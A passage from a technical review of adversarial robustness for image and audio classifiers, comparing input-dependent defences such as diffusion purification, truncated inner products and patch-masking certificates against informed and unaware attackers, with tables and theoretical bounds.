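Lin and colleagues then optimised perturbations through each defence on the page under attack. They used the exact gradient of the denoiser, averaged over two noise draws per step, and BPDA for JPEG. Each attack ran for 60 steps on all 60 pages:

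| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker | 95% interval, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 45.0–70.0% |
| Constant level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 38.3–63.3% |
| DC, level 0.3 outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 70.8–90.0% |
| Added noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 5.0–20.0% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 1.7–16.7% |

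Even under the informed attack, DC and the constant level are far ahead of JPEG. The intervals for DC and the constant level overlap widely, so the test does not show that DC is more robust. Both figures are upper bounds, and the attack may have come closer to its best result on one than on the other. In the longer attack described earlier, the constant level lost more accuracy than DC. However, accuracies on those 20 pages were much higher than in the main test, so the results cannot be used to correct the table.

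Raising the noise outside DC's mask from 0.2 to 0.3 added 23 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 2.3 points. This effect was much larger than the difference between DC and the constant, which suggests that the total amount of noise matters more than its placement. A constant level of 0.3 under the same attack would test this better.

SSNI and DiffCAP were tested against the informed attacker on only 20 pages. SSNI fell from 45.0% to 30.0% (10.0 to 50.0) and DiffCAP from 25.0% to 10.0% (0.0 to 25.0). Lin and colleagues did not test the constant level of 0.175 against this attacker. The main evidence against SSNI's estimate therefore still comes from tests with an attacker who does not know the defence.

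### A detector that decides whether to purify

Another approach is to purify only the inputs that look attacked. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) applies it to systems that distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. Strong purification can erase the faint traces that identify synthetic speech, so purifying every recording can make these systems less accurate even when nobody is attacking.

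The defence, DGAP, turns a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, which a diffusion model can purify. It then decides what to do in three steps:

1. Purify the recording lightly and measure how far the detector's "real speech" score falls.
2. Compare the fall with a threshold, η = μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the fall on recordings without an attack.
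3. If the fall is above η, purify the original recording strongly and classify the result. Otherwise, classify the original recording unchanged.

Suppose μ is 0.1, σ is 0.4 and γ is 2, so the threshold is 0.9. If light purification lowers an attacked recording's score from 3.0 to 0.5, the drop of 2.5 exceeds the threshold, so DGAP purifies the recording strongly. A genuine recording whose score drops from 2.0 to 1.8 passes unchanged.

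The study reports equal error rates, the error at the setting where the system rejects real speech as often as it accepts synthetic speech. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. In the next table, "uniform" is DiffPure at one level for every recording, and quantisation is a fixed rounding of the sound wave. The results against unaware attackers are averages over three attacks:

| Detector and defence | Clean, first test | Unaware attacker | Clean, second test | Informed attacker |
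|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, none | 1.2% | 52.6% | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| AASIST, uniform | 4.1% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 26.7% |
| AASIST, DGAP | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| AASIST, quantisation | 4.1% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| RawGAT-ST, none | 1.3% | 22.7% | 0.8% | 23.3% |
| RawGAT-ST, uniform | 3.2% | 8.1% | 4.2% | 14.2% |
| RawGAT-ST, DGAP | 1.7% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| RawGAT-ST, quantisation | 2.2% | 14.6% | 0.8% | 20.0% |

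DGAP's error rate is less than half that of uniform purification against unaware attackers, but its advantage shrinks to 1.7 percentage points on one detector and 0.8 on the other against informed attackers. The informed test used 120 synthetic and 120 real recordings, so these gaps amount to about two recordings and one recording, respectively.

DGAP's gate flagged over 90% of attacked recordings when the attacker was unaware of the defence, but only about a third when an informed attacker ran the attack through the whole defence. The informed attack kept the fall in score just below the threshold, even though the identity approximation described earlier gave it no gradient for the gate.

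A better gradient would probably raise the error rates of both purifiers. In SSNI's tests on images, DiffPure kept 81.9% accuracy against BPDA with the identity but only 48.0% against PGD with a surrogate gradient. Quantisation, a simple fixed transformation, probably faced a stronger attack than the purifiers did, because the identity approximates quantisation much more closely. It still had the lowest error on AASIST under the informed attack.

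### Gains on clean inputs and gains under attack

Estimated settings have a more dependable advantage on clean inputs than under attack, when the attacker controls the input that the estimate depends on. SSNI raised clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-10, and DGAP's clean error rates stayed within a point of those without a defence. An attacker cannot take this advantage away, because it concerns unaltered inputs.

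Part of DGAP's measured gain under attack comes from its gate reducing the damage to real speech. The error rate under attack covers both attacked synthetic speech and unaltered real speech, and uniform purification also damages the real recordings. In one development test, raising the uniform level from 160 to 280 steps increased the error under attack from 20.8% to 24.4%. Applying the stronger level only to flagged recordings lowered it to 9.3%.

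If attacks are rare, a defender may still prefer an estimated setting for its clean accuracy, or a gate for its speed. DGAP takes about 8 seconds for an ordinary recording on AASIST, compared with 42 seconds for strong purification.

A defender can also trade a gain in clean accuracy for more noise, and comparing defences at the same loss of clean accuracy accounts for this. On the shopping pages, the constant noise level protected better than SSNI at the same loss. A per-input estimate would reverse that result only if it rose reliably under attack, even when the attacker was trying to keep it low.

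## Attacks on a few coordinates: where input-dependence provably helps

Most tests of diffusion purifiers have used attacks that change every pixel slightly. Median filters outperformed fixed preprocessing by the most under ℓ0 attacks, which change only a few coordinates, but those attackers did not know about the filter. In a simple theoretical model where the attacker does know the defence, a rule that uses the input to decide which coordinates to drop is provably more robust than any fixed linear transformation.

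### Why a fixed linear transformation cannot help

In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) study two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution, with mean μ for one class, −μ for the other, and the same covariance matrix Σ for both. They scale the problem so that the best classifier gets 15.9% of unattacked inputs wrong. The attacker sees the input and its label, and may replace up to k coordinates with any values. The robust error is the share of inputs that the attacker can cause the classifier to mislabel.

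Without an attacker, the best classifier is linear. It returns the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products w_i x_i, with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ. An attacker can defeat it by changing any one coordinate with a non-zero weight, making that coordinate's product large enough to outweigh all the others. The only linear classifier that withstands this ignores its input and is wrong half the time, so the best robust error for a linear classifier is 1/2. Delgosha and colleagues give 1/2 for every linear classifier, but by their definition the error is 1 whenever any weight is non-zero.

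A fixed linear transformation does not change this, since

⟨w, Ax⟩ = ⟨Aᵀw, x⟩,

which is another linear classifier. No blur or PCA projection can protect a linear classifier against even one unlimited change.

### Dropping the most extreme products

Delgosha and colleagues replace the sum with a truncated inner product. It sorts the products w_i x_i from largest to smallest, s₁ to s_d, and leaves out the k largest and the k smallest:

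⟨w, x⟩_k = s_{k+1} + … + s_{d−k}.

This is the same as setting 2k coordinates to zero before applying the linear classifier, with the input determining which ones.

Suppose all seven weights are 1 and the input is (1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, −0.2, 0.7), which sums to 5.5. The attacker changes the first entry to −100. The plain sum becomes −95.7 and the label flips. With k = 1, truncation drops −100 and 1.1, and the remaining five entries sum to 3.2, the lowest truncated sum the attacker can reach by changing one entry.

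With k = 3, only the middle value remains, as in a median filter. An attacker allowed to change three entries can make 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 very negative. The middle value then becomes −0.2, which flips the label.

Let M be the size of the largest product in the clean input x, ignoring its sign. For any attacked input x′ that differs from x in at most k coordinates,

|⟨w, x′⟩_k − ⟨w, x⟩| ≤ 8kM.

The proof has two steps:

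1. Dropping 2k products from the clean input changes its sum by at most 2kM.
2. The attack changes the truncated sum by at most 6kM. Any product larger than M must be one that the attacker changed, so it is among the k largest or k smallest and drops out. Up to 2k products count only before the attack and up to 2k only after it, which contributes at most 4kM. Up to k more count both times but have changed, by at most 2M each.

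In the example, the bound is 9.6 and the actual difference is 2.3. The bound exceeds the clean sum of 5.5, so it cannot guarantee the label here. It becomes useful when many coordinates each contribute a little.

The full method, FilTrun, discards a fixed set of coordinates (filtration) and then truncates. The discarded coordinates are the most informative and also the most useful to an attacker. In one example, the first coordinate has a mean of d^(−1/3) and the others have means of about d^(−1/2). With a million coordinates, the guarantee covers roughly 100 changes if the classifier keeps the first coordinate and 1,000 if it doesn't, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap may come from the proof, which treats every product as if it could be as large as the first.

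### A threshold near √d

The optimality theorem applies when Σ is diagonal, so that the coordinates are independent within each class. Let ν_i = μ_i/σ_i be the strength of the signal in coordinate i, where σ_i is its standard deviation. The squares of the ν_i add up to 1. Take the strongest coordinates until their squares add up to at least c², and let S be the sum of their |ν_i|. Write Φ̄(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Then:

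- If k is at most S/log d, FilTrun's robust error is at most about Φ̄(√(1 − c²)).
- If k is at least S · log d, every classifier's robust error is at least about Φ̄(√(1 − c²)).

The approximations become exact as d grows. Apart from the logarithmic factors, no classifier can do better than FilTrun.

The second part uses an attack that removes all information about the label from chosen coordinates. Suppose the label is +1 and a coordinate has a positive mean. The attacker leaves negative values unchanged. It keeps a positive value with probability equal to the value's density under label −1 divided by its density under label +1, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. With the mirror-image rule for label −1, the coordinate has the same distribution under both labels.

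The attacker changes each coordinate with probability at most about 0.8|ν_i|. If 10,000 coordinates are equally informative, each |ν_i| is 0.01, and an average of about 80 changes erases the label completely.

When all coordinates are equally informative, this produces a phase transition. If k grows more slowly than √d by more than logarithmic factors, the best robust error stays at 15.9%, the same as with no attacker. If k grows faster than √d by more than logarithmic factors, no classifier does better than guessing.

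Other problems have no such threshold. In one example, the coordinates form blocks of size one, two, four and so on, and each block carries an equal share of the signal. The strongest coordinates are in the smallest blocks, so the attacker can erase them by changing only a few coordinates, and the lowest achievable error rises gradually with k. By the theorem, it is about 24% at k = d^(1/4) and 31% at k = d^(3/8). (The paper's formula for this example omits a square root.) A robust classifier has to ignore the strong coordinates, which also raises its error on clean inputs.

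These results apply when d is very large. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values. At that size, with equally informative coordinates, FilTrun's guaranteed error is below 50% only for k = 1 or 2, although its actual error may be much lower.

In *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022), the same researchers extend the threshold beyond normal distributions. Each coordinate is now yμ + z, where y is the label, μ = c/√d for a constant c, and z is independent noise with a known density q. The density must be smooth, positive everywhere and free of extreme behaviour in its tails. The classifier computes

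log( q(x_i − μ) / q(x_i + μ) )

for each coordinate, drops the k largest and k smallest results and returns the sign of the sum. Below √d changes it approaches the best error on clean inputs, and above √d no classifier beats guessing.

### Clipping reaches the same threshold

The impossibility result rules out linear transformations, but a fixed transformation can be nonlinear. Clipping, for example, replaces any value outside a set range with the nearest end of that range, and it applies the same rule to every input.

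With 10,000 equally informative coordinates of variance 1, clipping each one to between −5 and 5 almost never changes a clean input. The coordinates' sum has a mean of 100 for the label +1 and a standard deviation of 100. After clipping, an attacker who changes one coordinate can move the sum by at most 10, so five changes raise the error from 15.9% to at most about 31%. As the number of coordinates d grows, the clipping range has to widen only as √(log d), so clipping tolerates nearly √d changes, as truncation does.

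Clipping is unnecessary with some kinds of noise. If z follows the logistic distribution, which meets the conditions of the 2022 theorem, no coordinate can contribute more than 2c/√d to the log-likelihood sum, so the ordinary classifier withstands any number of changed coordinates well below √d.

The theory therefore proves that a linear classifier needs a nonlinear step and that truncation is one that works, but not that the step has to depend on the whole input. In practice, the defender needs to know the attacker's budget k to use truncation, and the normal range of each coordinate to use clipping.

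A nonlinear base classifier may not need either one. Delgosha and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that every piecewise linear classifier fails under ℓ0 attacks, including networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. That claim cannot hold without further conditions, because the truncated sum is piecewise linear for fixed weights and a large enough ReLU network can compute it. Whether training would produce such a network is an open question.

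### Truncation in neural networks

In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) tested this by building truncation into networks. For MNIST digits, they replaced every inner product in the first layer with a truncated one that drops the 10 largest and 10 smallest products. For CIFAR images, they applied truncation before the first layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network that the theory does not cover.

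They trained networks with and without truncation on pictures from sparse-rs, a query attack that searches at random for a set of pixels to change. The attacker could use pixel values up to 100 times the ordinary range. The last three columns give robust accuracy after different numbers of queries per picture:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Pixels changed | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
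|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 3 | 95.5% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 8 | 85.9% | 73.2% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 87.7% | 3 | 64.5% | 52.7% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR, truncated | 87.3% | 3 | 77.7% | 71.7% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 87.7% | 8 | 52.9% | 40.2% | 26.4% |
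| CIFAR, truncated | 87.3% | 8 | 70.7% | 61.3% | 53.1% |

Clean accuracy is almost the same with and without truncation, so a loss of clean accuracy cannot explain the gains. The ordinary MNIST network did not learn anything like truncation by itself, at least with this training. But most of the accuracies under attack were still falling at 5,000 queries, so the true values may be much lower. Beliaev and colleagues' main tests also include no gradient attack, which could be designed to keep the changed products just inside the cut-off.

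The unlimited range also favours truncation, because real pixels have a fixed minimum and maximum. Beliaev and colleagues measured the effect with the Pointwise attack, which adds extreme pixels and then restores as many as it can while the label stays wrong. These are the median numbers of changed pixels it needed:

| Network | 100 times the ordinary range | Ordinary range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1 | 13 |
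| MNIST, truncated | 17 | 21 |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR, truncated | 11 | 17 |

Clipping pixels to their ordinary range restricts every attacker to the setting in the last column. On MNIST, clipping alone would raise the ordinary network's median from 1 to 13, most of the way to the truncated network's 17. On CIFAR, clipping alone would give a median of only 3, compared with 17 for truncation and clipping together. The CIFAR result is better evidence for truncation, though it comes from a simple attack.

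Input-dependence alone does not protect against an attacker who can set pixels to any value. Analysis by Synthesis, an MNIST defence that fits generative models to each digit at test time, withstood a median of 22 changed pixels when their values stayed within the ordinary range. When Beliaev and colleagues allowed values outside that range, changing one pixel was enough to defeat the defence.

FilTrun requires the defender to know the data distribution, and choosing which coordinates to discard takes a lot of computation. Training can replace that choice by setting the weights of vulnerable coordinates to zero. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) proves that for any data distribution, a truncated linear classifier trained on attacked examples approaches the best classifier of its kind as the training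 set grows. The proof assumes that the attack used in training always finds a successful change if one exists. The guarantee also needs a lot of data. For digits with 784 pixels, 60,000 training examples and k = 10, the main error term is about 1.1 times an unspecified constant, so the guarantee is uninformative unless that constant is small.

### Guessing where a patch is

An adversarial patch is a small region whose pixels the attacker controls completely, such as a printed sticker. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224-by-224 picture and contains 3,072 values, about eight times √d. In the Gaussian model, an attacker who can freely change that many values could erase the label. But patch pixels have to lie together, so a defender can remove all of them by covering one region.

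Local gradient smoothing estimates the patch's location from the image. Patches often contain dense, sharp changes in pixel value, so the defence suppresses areas that have them. An attacker who knows this can add a term to the loss that penalises sharp changes and search for a smoother patch that still works. This is the two-term attack described earlier, and the setting the attacker manipulates is the location estimate.

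*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by two other groups as evidence that local gradient smoothing and an earlier defence are vulnerable. It gives no accuracies for these attacks, so the citation supports doubts about guessing the location but does not show how much protection remains.

### Covering every possible location

PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence, avoids the guess by using a fixed set of masks that together cover every possible patch position. A 32-pixel patch can start at 193 positions in a row of 224 pixels. A 64-pixel mask completely covers the patch at 33 of these positions, so six masks are enough for each direction and 36 for the whole picture.

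In Zhou and colleagues' description, the defence labels a picture as follows:

1. Classify the picture without a mask and under each single mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the unmasked one, and add every possible second mask.
3. If adding a second mask never changes the label for one of these first masks, return that label. If no mask passes, return the unmasked label.

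The picture is certified if the classifier returns the true label on the clean version under every pair of masks. Some mask covers the patch, and under that mask the attacked and clean pictures are identical, so the label is correct whatever second mask the defence adds. If another first mask gives a wrong label, adding the covering mask second gives the true label, so the wrong label fails the test. If the unmasked label is already correct, no wrong label can replace it.

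PatchCleanser uses fixed masks, but its choice of label depends on the classifier's predictions for the input. An attacker cannot exploit that choice on a certified image, because the proof holds for every possible patch.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the defence labels correctly and can certify. Unlike accuracy under an attack, it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. The PatchCleanser figures in the table come from Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, and the others from Zhou and colleagues. All are for ImageNet and a single 2% patch:

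| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCURE, a faster successor | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| VOT-CrossCert, based on smoothing | 71.4% | 41.2% |

The vision transformer has 84.8% clean accuracy without a defence, so PatchCleanser lowers it by less than one point. PatchCleanser's guarantee holds only if the attacker uses one patch no larger than the assumed size.

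Lyu and colleagues claim 75.5% certified accuracy for their own defence, CertMask, in the same setting. It uses one round of masks, arranged so that exactly six of them cover any patch. If the labels disagree and one appears exactly six times, CertMask returns it. Otherwise, it returns the most common label. The theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote returns the true label.

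The vote can fail even when the six covering masks give the correct label, "cat". If the patch turns all but one of the other masked pictures into "dog", "cat" appears seven times instead of six, and the vote returns "dog". So the 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

PatchCleanser's certificate also depends heavily on the base classifier, which has to recognise pictures with large parts missing. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to traffic signs with a 2.4% patch. With ordinary training, the defence certified 1.7% of pictures for one network and 4.8% for another. After training on masked pictures, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%.

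The same study tested patches built against the undefended classifier. PatchCleanser's masks cover every location, but they helped on these attacked images only when the classifier had been trained to handle them. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 72.8% on one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% on the other. With mask-aware training, accuracy was 80.9% and 85.7%.

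### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

Standard certificates start from a clean picture with a known label. A deployed system has neither, so it must check whether its labels for masked copies of the picture agree with its label for the unmasked picture. Zhou and colleagues prove that no successfully attacked version of a certified picture can pass this check. The patch changes the label of the unmasked picture, but the mask that covers the patch restores the true label, so the labels disagree.

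The MRCert defence chooses how many masks to use based on the classifier's predictions. It first tries every pair of masks. If the predicted labels disagree, it looks for a single mask for which adding any two more masks never changes the label. It certifies the result if adding any three more masks never changes it either.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches. Among the pictures that fooled the base classifier, MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE certified none. The input-dependent number of masks therefore provides a guarantee that the earlier masking defences cannot. But MRCert correctly labelled 62.4% of the 500 patched pictures, compared with 67.6% for PatchCURE. Its certified accuracy on clean pictures was also lower for 32-pixel patches, at 39.5% compared with 53.4%.

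## Small changes to every coordinate: what theory allows

Against ℓ0 attacks, a rule that uses the input to choose which coordinates to drop can beat every fixed linear transformation. Attackers with an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget can change every coordinate, but only slightly, and there is much less theoretical support for using input-dependent defences against them.

### An input-dependent defence is still one function

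A deterministic defence f(g(x)) is a single function H from pictures to labels, and its robust accuracy depends only on H. A static classifier that computed H directly would withstand exactly the same perturbations, so the most robust static classifier is at least as robust as any deterministic preprocessing defence. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) makes a similar point about smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. A defender can run smoothing at test time or build it into the classifier, and the built-in version counts as a static defence.

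This argument compares the defence with the best possible function, which nobody knows how to build. For a given base classifier, input-dependent preprocessing can still beat a fixed transformation. Suppose f labels at least one stored picture of each class correctly, and H* is the most robust classifier possible. Let g replace each input with the stored picture of the class H* assigns to that input. Then f(g(x)) = H*(x), even if f with a blur in front of it has no robustness. Because g does all the classifying, the example shows only that preprocessing can in principle make a weak classifier robust.

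Input-dependent preprocessing may also require less training. A diffusion purifier learns only from clean images, and running it for 100 steps is like adding a network 100 times as deep as the denoiser. A fixed network might match it, but would need to be trained separately.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to calculate the limit on H* for two classes. If two pictures from different classes are within 2ε of each other, some third picture is within ε of both. The attacker can turn either into the third, and the defence gives that picture only one label, so it fails on at least one of the two. With 2,000 pictures per class and 200 such pairs that share no picture, every deterministic defence gets at least 200 of the 4,000 pictures wrong, or 5%. The largest possible number of these pairs gives the exact minimum error.

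They applied this to two classes from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarially trained networks had higher error than the minimum, and the gap grew with the attack budget. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the classes were so far apart that the minimum was not very informative. The calculation covers only the sampled pictures, so the limit for all pictures could be stricter. Still, the calculated minimum allows much better defences, static or input-dependent.

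### What randomness changes

A random defence draws a new function for each input, and the attacker must choose δ before the draw. With two classes, such a defence cannot beat the best deterministic classifier. At a picture that both classes can reach, the probabilities of the two labels add up to at most 1, so the pairing argument gives the same minimum error.

With three classes, randomness can help. Take one picture each of a cat, a dog and a fox, all equally common. Suppose the attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture, but not all three. A deterministic defence protects the cat only if it labels both of the cat's shared pictures "cat", which leaves the dog and the fox unprotected. The same applies to the other two animals, so the defence's robust accuracy is at most one in three. If the defence instead flips a fair coin to choose between the two animals each shared picture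 could have come from, it labels every animal correctly half the time, whichever shared picture the attacker chooses.

If the attacker knows the coin flips, accuracy falls to 25%, which is worse than the best deterministic defence. A random choice among static classifiers would also achieve 50% accuracy, so the gain comes from randomness, not input-dependence.

The argument also assumes that each answer depends on only one input. Some defences use several test inputs for each answer, as the reverse attack did when it took its comparison pictures from the same batch. Such a defence is a function from whole batches to labels, and the attacker may control more than one picture in the batch.

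### Gaussian classes: a linear classifier is enough

In the Gaussian model from the previous section, with means μ and −μ and covariance matrix Σ, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that a linear classifier has the lowest robust error of all classifiers, for any convex budget that is symmetric about zero. This includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. In terms of the normal tail probability Φ̄, the lowest error is

Φ̄(α), where α = min ‖Σ^(−1/2)(μ − δ)‖₂ over all δ within the budget.

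In the proof, the attacker subtracts the same δ from every input of the first class and adds it to every input of the second, which moves the means to μ − δ and −(μ − δ). With the attacker's best δ, no classifier can separate the shifted classes with an error below Φ̄(α). A suitable linear classifier has exactly this error under the worst attack within the budget, so no purifier can improve on it.

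For an ℓ∞ budget of ε and Σ equal to the identity matrix, the attacker moves each coordinate's mean towards zero by ε, or all the way if it is closer than that. For example, take one strong coordinate with mean 1.5, 400 weak ones with mean 0.1 and a budget of 0.1. The attack erases the weak coordinates and lowers the strong mean to 1.4:

| Linear classifier | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
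| Best on clean inputs, uses all 401 coordinates | 0.6% | 20.0% |
| Best under attack, uses only the strong coordinate | 6.7% | 8.1% |

A defender can turn the first classifier into the second by setting the 400 weak coordinates to zero for every input. This fixed transformation achieves the lowest robust error of any possible defence. More generally, the defender multiplies coordinate i by 1 − ε/|μ_i|, or by zero if this factor is negative.

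The fixed mask raises the clean error by 6 points, which leaves open whether an input-dependent defence could balance clean and robust accuracy better. For ℓ2 attacks, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows that any classifier can be matched or beaten by a linear one on both clean and attacked inputs if Σ is the identity matrix and the attack budget is smaller than the length of μ. Input-dependence therefore gives no advantage in this model, even when defences are compared at equal clean error.

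Their result also covers classes that are not equally common. Suppose μ has length 1, one class makes up 20% of inputs and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The best clean classifier chooses the rare class when an input's component along μ exceeds 0.69. The best robust classifier doubles this threshold to 1.39. By their formulas, the higher threshold raises clean error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%. The defender can make this change by subtracting one fixed vector from every input.

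For ℓ∞ attacks on classes of unequal size, Dobriban and colleagues prove that their rule is the best linear classifier, but their proof that it also beats all nonlinear ones covers only the case where μ has a single non-zero coordinate. With three classes whose means lie on a line, they conjecture that two parallel boundaries are optimal and prove it for some cases. If the middle class is rare enough, the best robust classifier never predicts it, because a narrow region between two others protects hardly any inputs.

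All these models assume that the classes have the same bell shape and differ only in their means, so without an attacker a linear classifier is already the best or close to it. Photographs don't fit this description. The results show that input-dependence has no general advantage under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but they don't rule out an advantage for images.

### Keeping the largest coefficients

Input-dependence can help when each input consists of a few patterns from a known set, but different inputs use different patterns. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, assume that every clean input is a weighted sum of at most K out of N patterns ψ₁ to ψ_N. The patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their preprocessing, which they call a sparsifying front end, has three steps:

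1. Compute the N coefficients of the input, ψ_iᵀx.
2. Keep the K largest, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
3. Add up the kept patterns, each multiplied by its coefficient.

A clean input passes through unchanged. Suppose that an attack e does not change which coefficients the front end keeps, and let P be the projection onto the kept patterns. The output is then x + Pe. For a linear classifier with weights w, the score changes by

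wᵀPe = eᵀ(Pw).

Without the front end, the strongest ℓ∞ attack changes each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker doesn't know about the front end and uses the same perturbation against it, the score changes by ε|sgn(w)ᵀPw|. An attacker who knows about the front end uses the signs of Pw instead and changes the score by ε‖Pw‖₁.

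To estimate the benefit, Marzi and colleagues treat the weights as independent random numbers, symmetric about zero, with average absolute value m. Without the front end, the attack changes the score by about εNm. With it, each of the K kept patterns adds εm on average to the change caused by the unaware attack, because the pattern's squared entries add up to 1. The total is εKm, so the front end reduces the attack's effect to K/N of its original size.

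The informed attacker does better than the unaware one. The sum ‖Pw‖₁ is at most √N times the length of Pw, and that length is about √K times the standard deviation of the weights. If the weights are normally distributed and the front end keeps 2% of the coefficients, the informed attack retains at most about 18% of its original effect, compared with 2% for the unaware attack. Marzi and colleagues prove a stronger bound, K/N up to logarithmic factors, for patterns that each cover only a small part of the input.

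All of this depends on the attack not changing which coefficients are kept. Let λ be the smallest absolute value among the kept coefficients of the clean input, and let M be the largest ‖ψ_i‖₁. An attack can change any coefficient by at most εM. A kept coefficient therefore stays above λ − εM, and a discarded one rises from zero to at most εM. The selection cannot change if

λ > 2εM.

### A four-pixel example

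Take four pixels, measured as differences from mid-grey, and these patterns:

- ψ₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2
- ψ₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
- ψ₃ = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2
- ψ₄ = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2

The input is x = (20, 20, −20, −20), whose only non-zero coefficient is 40, for ψ₂. The front end keeps one coefficient. λ exceeds 32, as the condition requires when ε = 8 and M = 2. The classifier has weights (2, −1, 1, −2) and gives the input a score of 40. A negative score would mean the wrong label.

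The unaware attack changes the pixels to (12, 28, −28, −12). Without the front end, the score falls from 40 to −8 and the label is wrong. With the front end, the coefficient of ψ₂ is still 40 and the others are discarded, which restores the clean input exactly. An informed attacker instead chooses (12, 12, −12, −12), which lowers the kept coefficient to 24. The score falls from 40 to 24, and the label is still correct.

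A fixed projection onto ψ₂ would work as well on this input, but it would erase an input like (30, −30, 0, 0), which consists only of ψ₃. If clean inputs can use any of the four patterns, a fixed projection that preserves every clean input must keep all four, so it removes none of the attack. The input-dependent front end can discard three patterns each time because the one it keeps depends on the input.

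The advantage can disappear when the condition fails. Suppose the clean input is (7, 7, −7, −7), with a coefficient of 14 for ψ₂. The attacker lowers the first two pixels by 8, which gives (−1, −1, −7, −7). The coefficient for ψ₂ falls to 6 and the one for ψ₁ becomes −8, so the front end now keeps ψ₁ and returns (−4, −4, −4, −4). This output has no edge, and its first two pixels differ from their clean values by 11 levels, more than the attacker's budget.

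### The evidence from handwritten digits

Marzi and colleagues tested the front end on telling 3s from 7s in MNIST with a linear classifier. They kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients, about 16 for a 784-pixel digit, and retrained the classifier on the processed digits. The attacker could change each pixel by one-eighth of the full brightness range:

| Attack | No front end | Front end |
|---|---|---|
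| None | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Unaware | 0% | 97.3% |
| Informed | Not applicable | 94.6% |

The informed attack relied on the front end keeping the same coefficients, so it was not designed to change which ones were selected. When the front end kept many more coefficients, this attack did worse than the unaware one, which Marzi and colleagues attribute to the assumption failing. They note that an iterative attack could easily do better there. At 2%, they found that the assumption held only approximately, so 94.6% is an upper bound that a better attack might lower.

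The comparison also lacks a robustly trained linear classifier without the front end. The strongest ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers a linear score by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so a defender can train directly against the worst case. The ordinary classifier's 0% is a weak baseline, and training alone might provide some of the improvement. Another useful comparison would be a fixed projection with a retrained classifier.

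Two later papers extend the idea to neural networks. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018) argues that natural data must be sparse in some basis, since otherwise learning from it would take far too many examples. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) treats a network as linear near each input, which works if a small perturbation switches few ReLU units on or off. The weights of this approximation vary with the input, and the attacker can compute them.

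### Turning a detector into a classifier

Searching near the input for a picture that passes a test can also provide robustness, if the test is itself robust. Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) starts with a classifier D that can reject an input instead of labelling it. D is robust at distance ε on a picture x with true label y if it returns y for x and either returns y or rejects for every picture within ε of x.

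Now build a classifier C that never rejects. Given an input z, C searches all pictures within ε/2 of z for one that D accepts, and returns D's label for it. If there is none, C returns any label. C is robust at distance ε/2 wherever D is robust at ε:

1. If the attacker moves x to z by at most ε/2, then x itself is within ε/2 of z and D accepts it. The search therefore has something to find.
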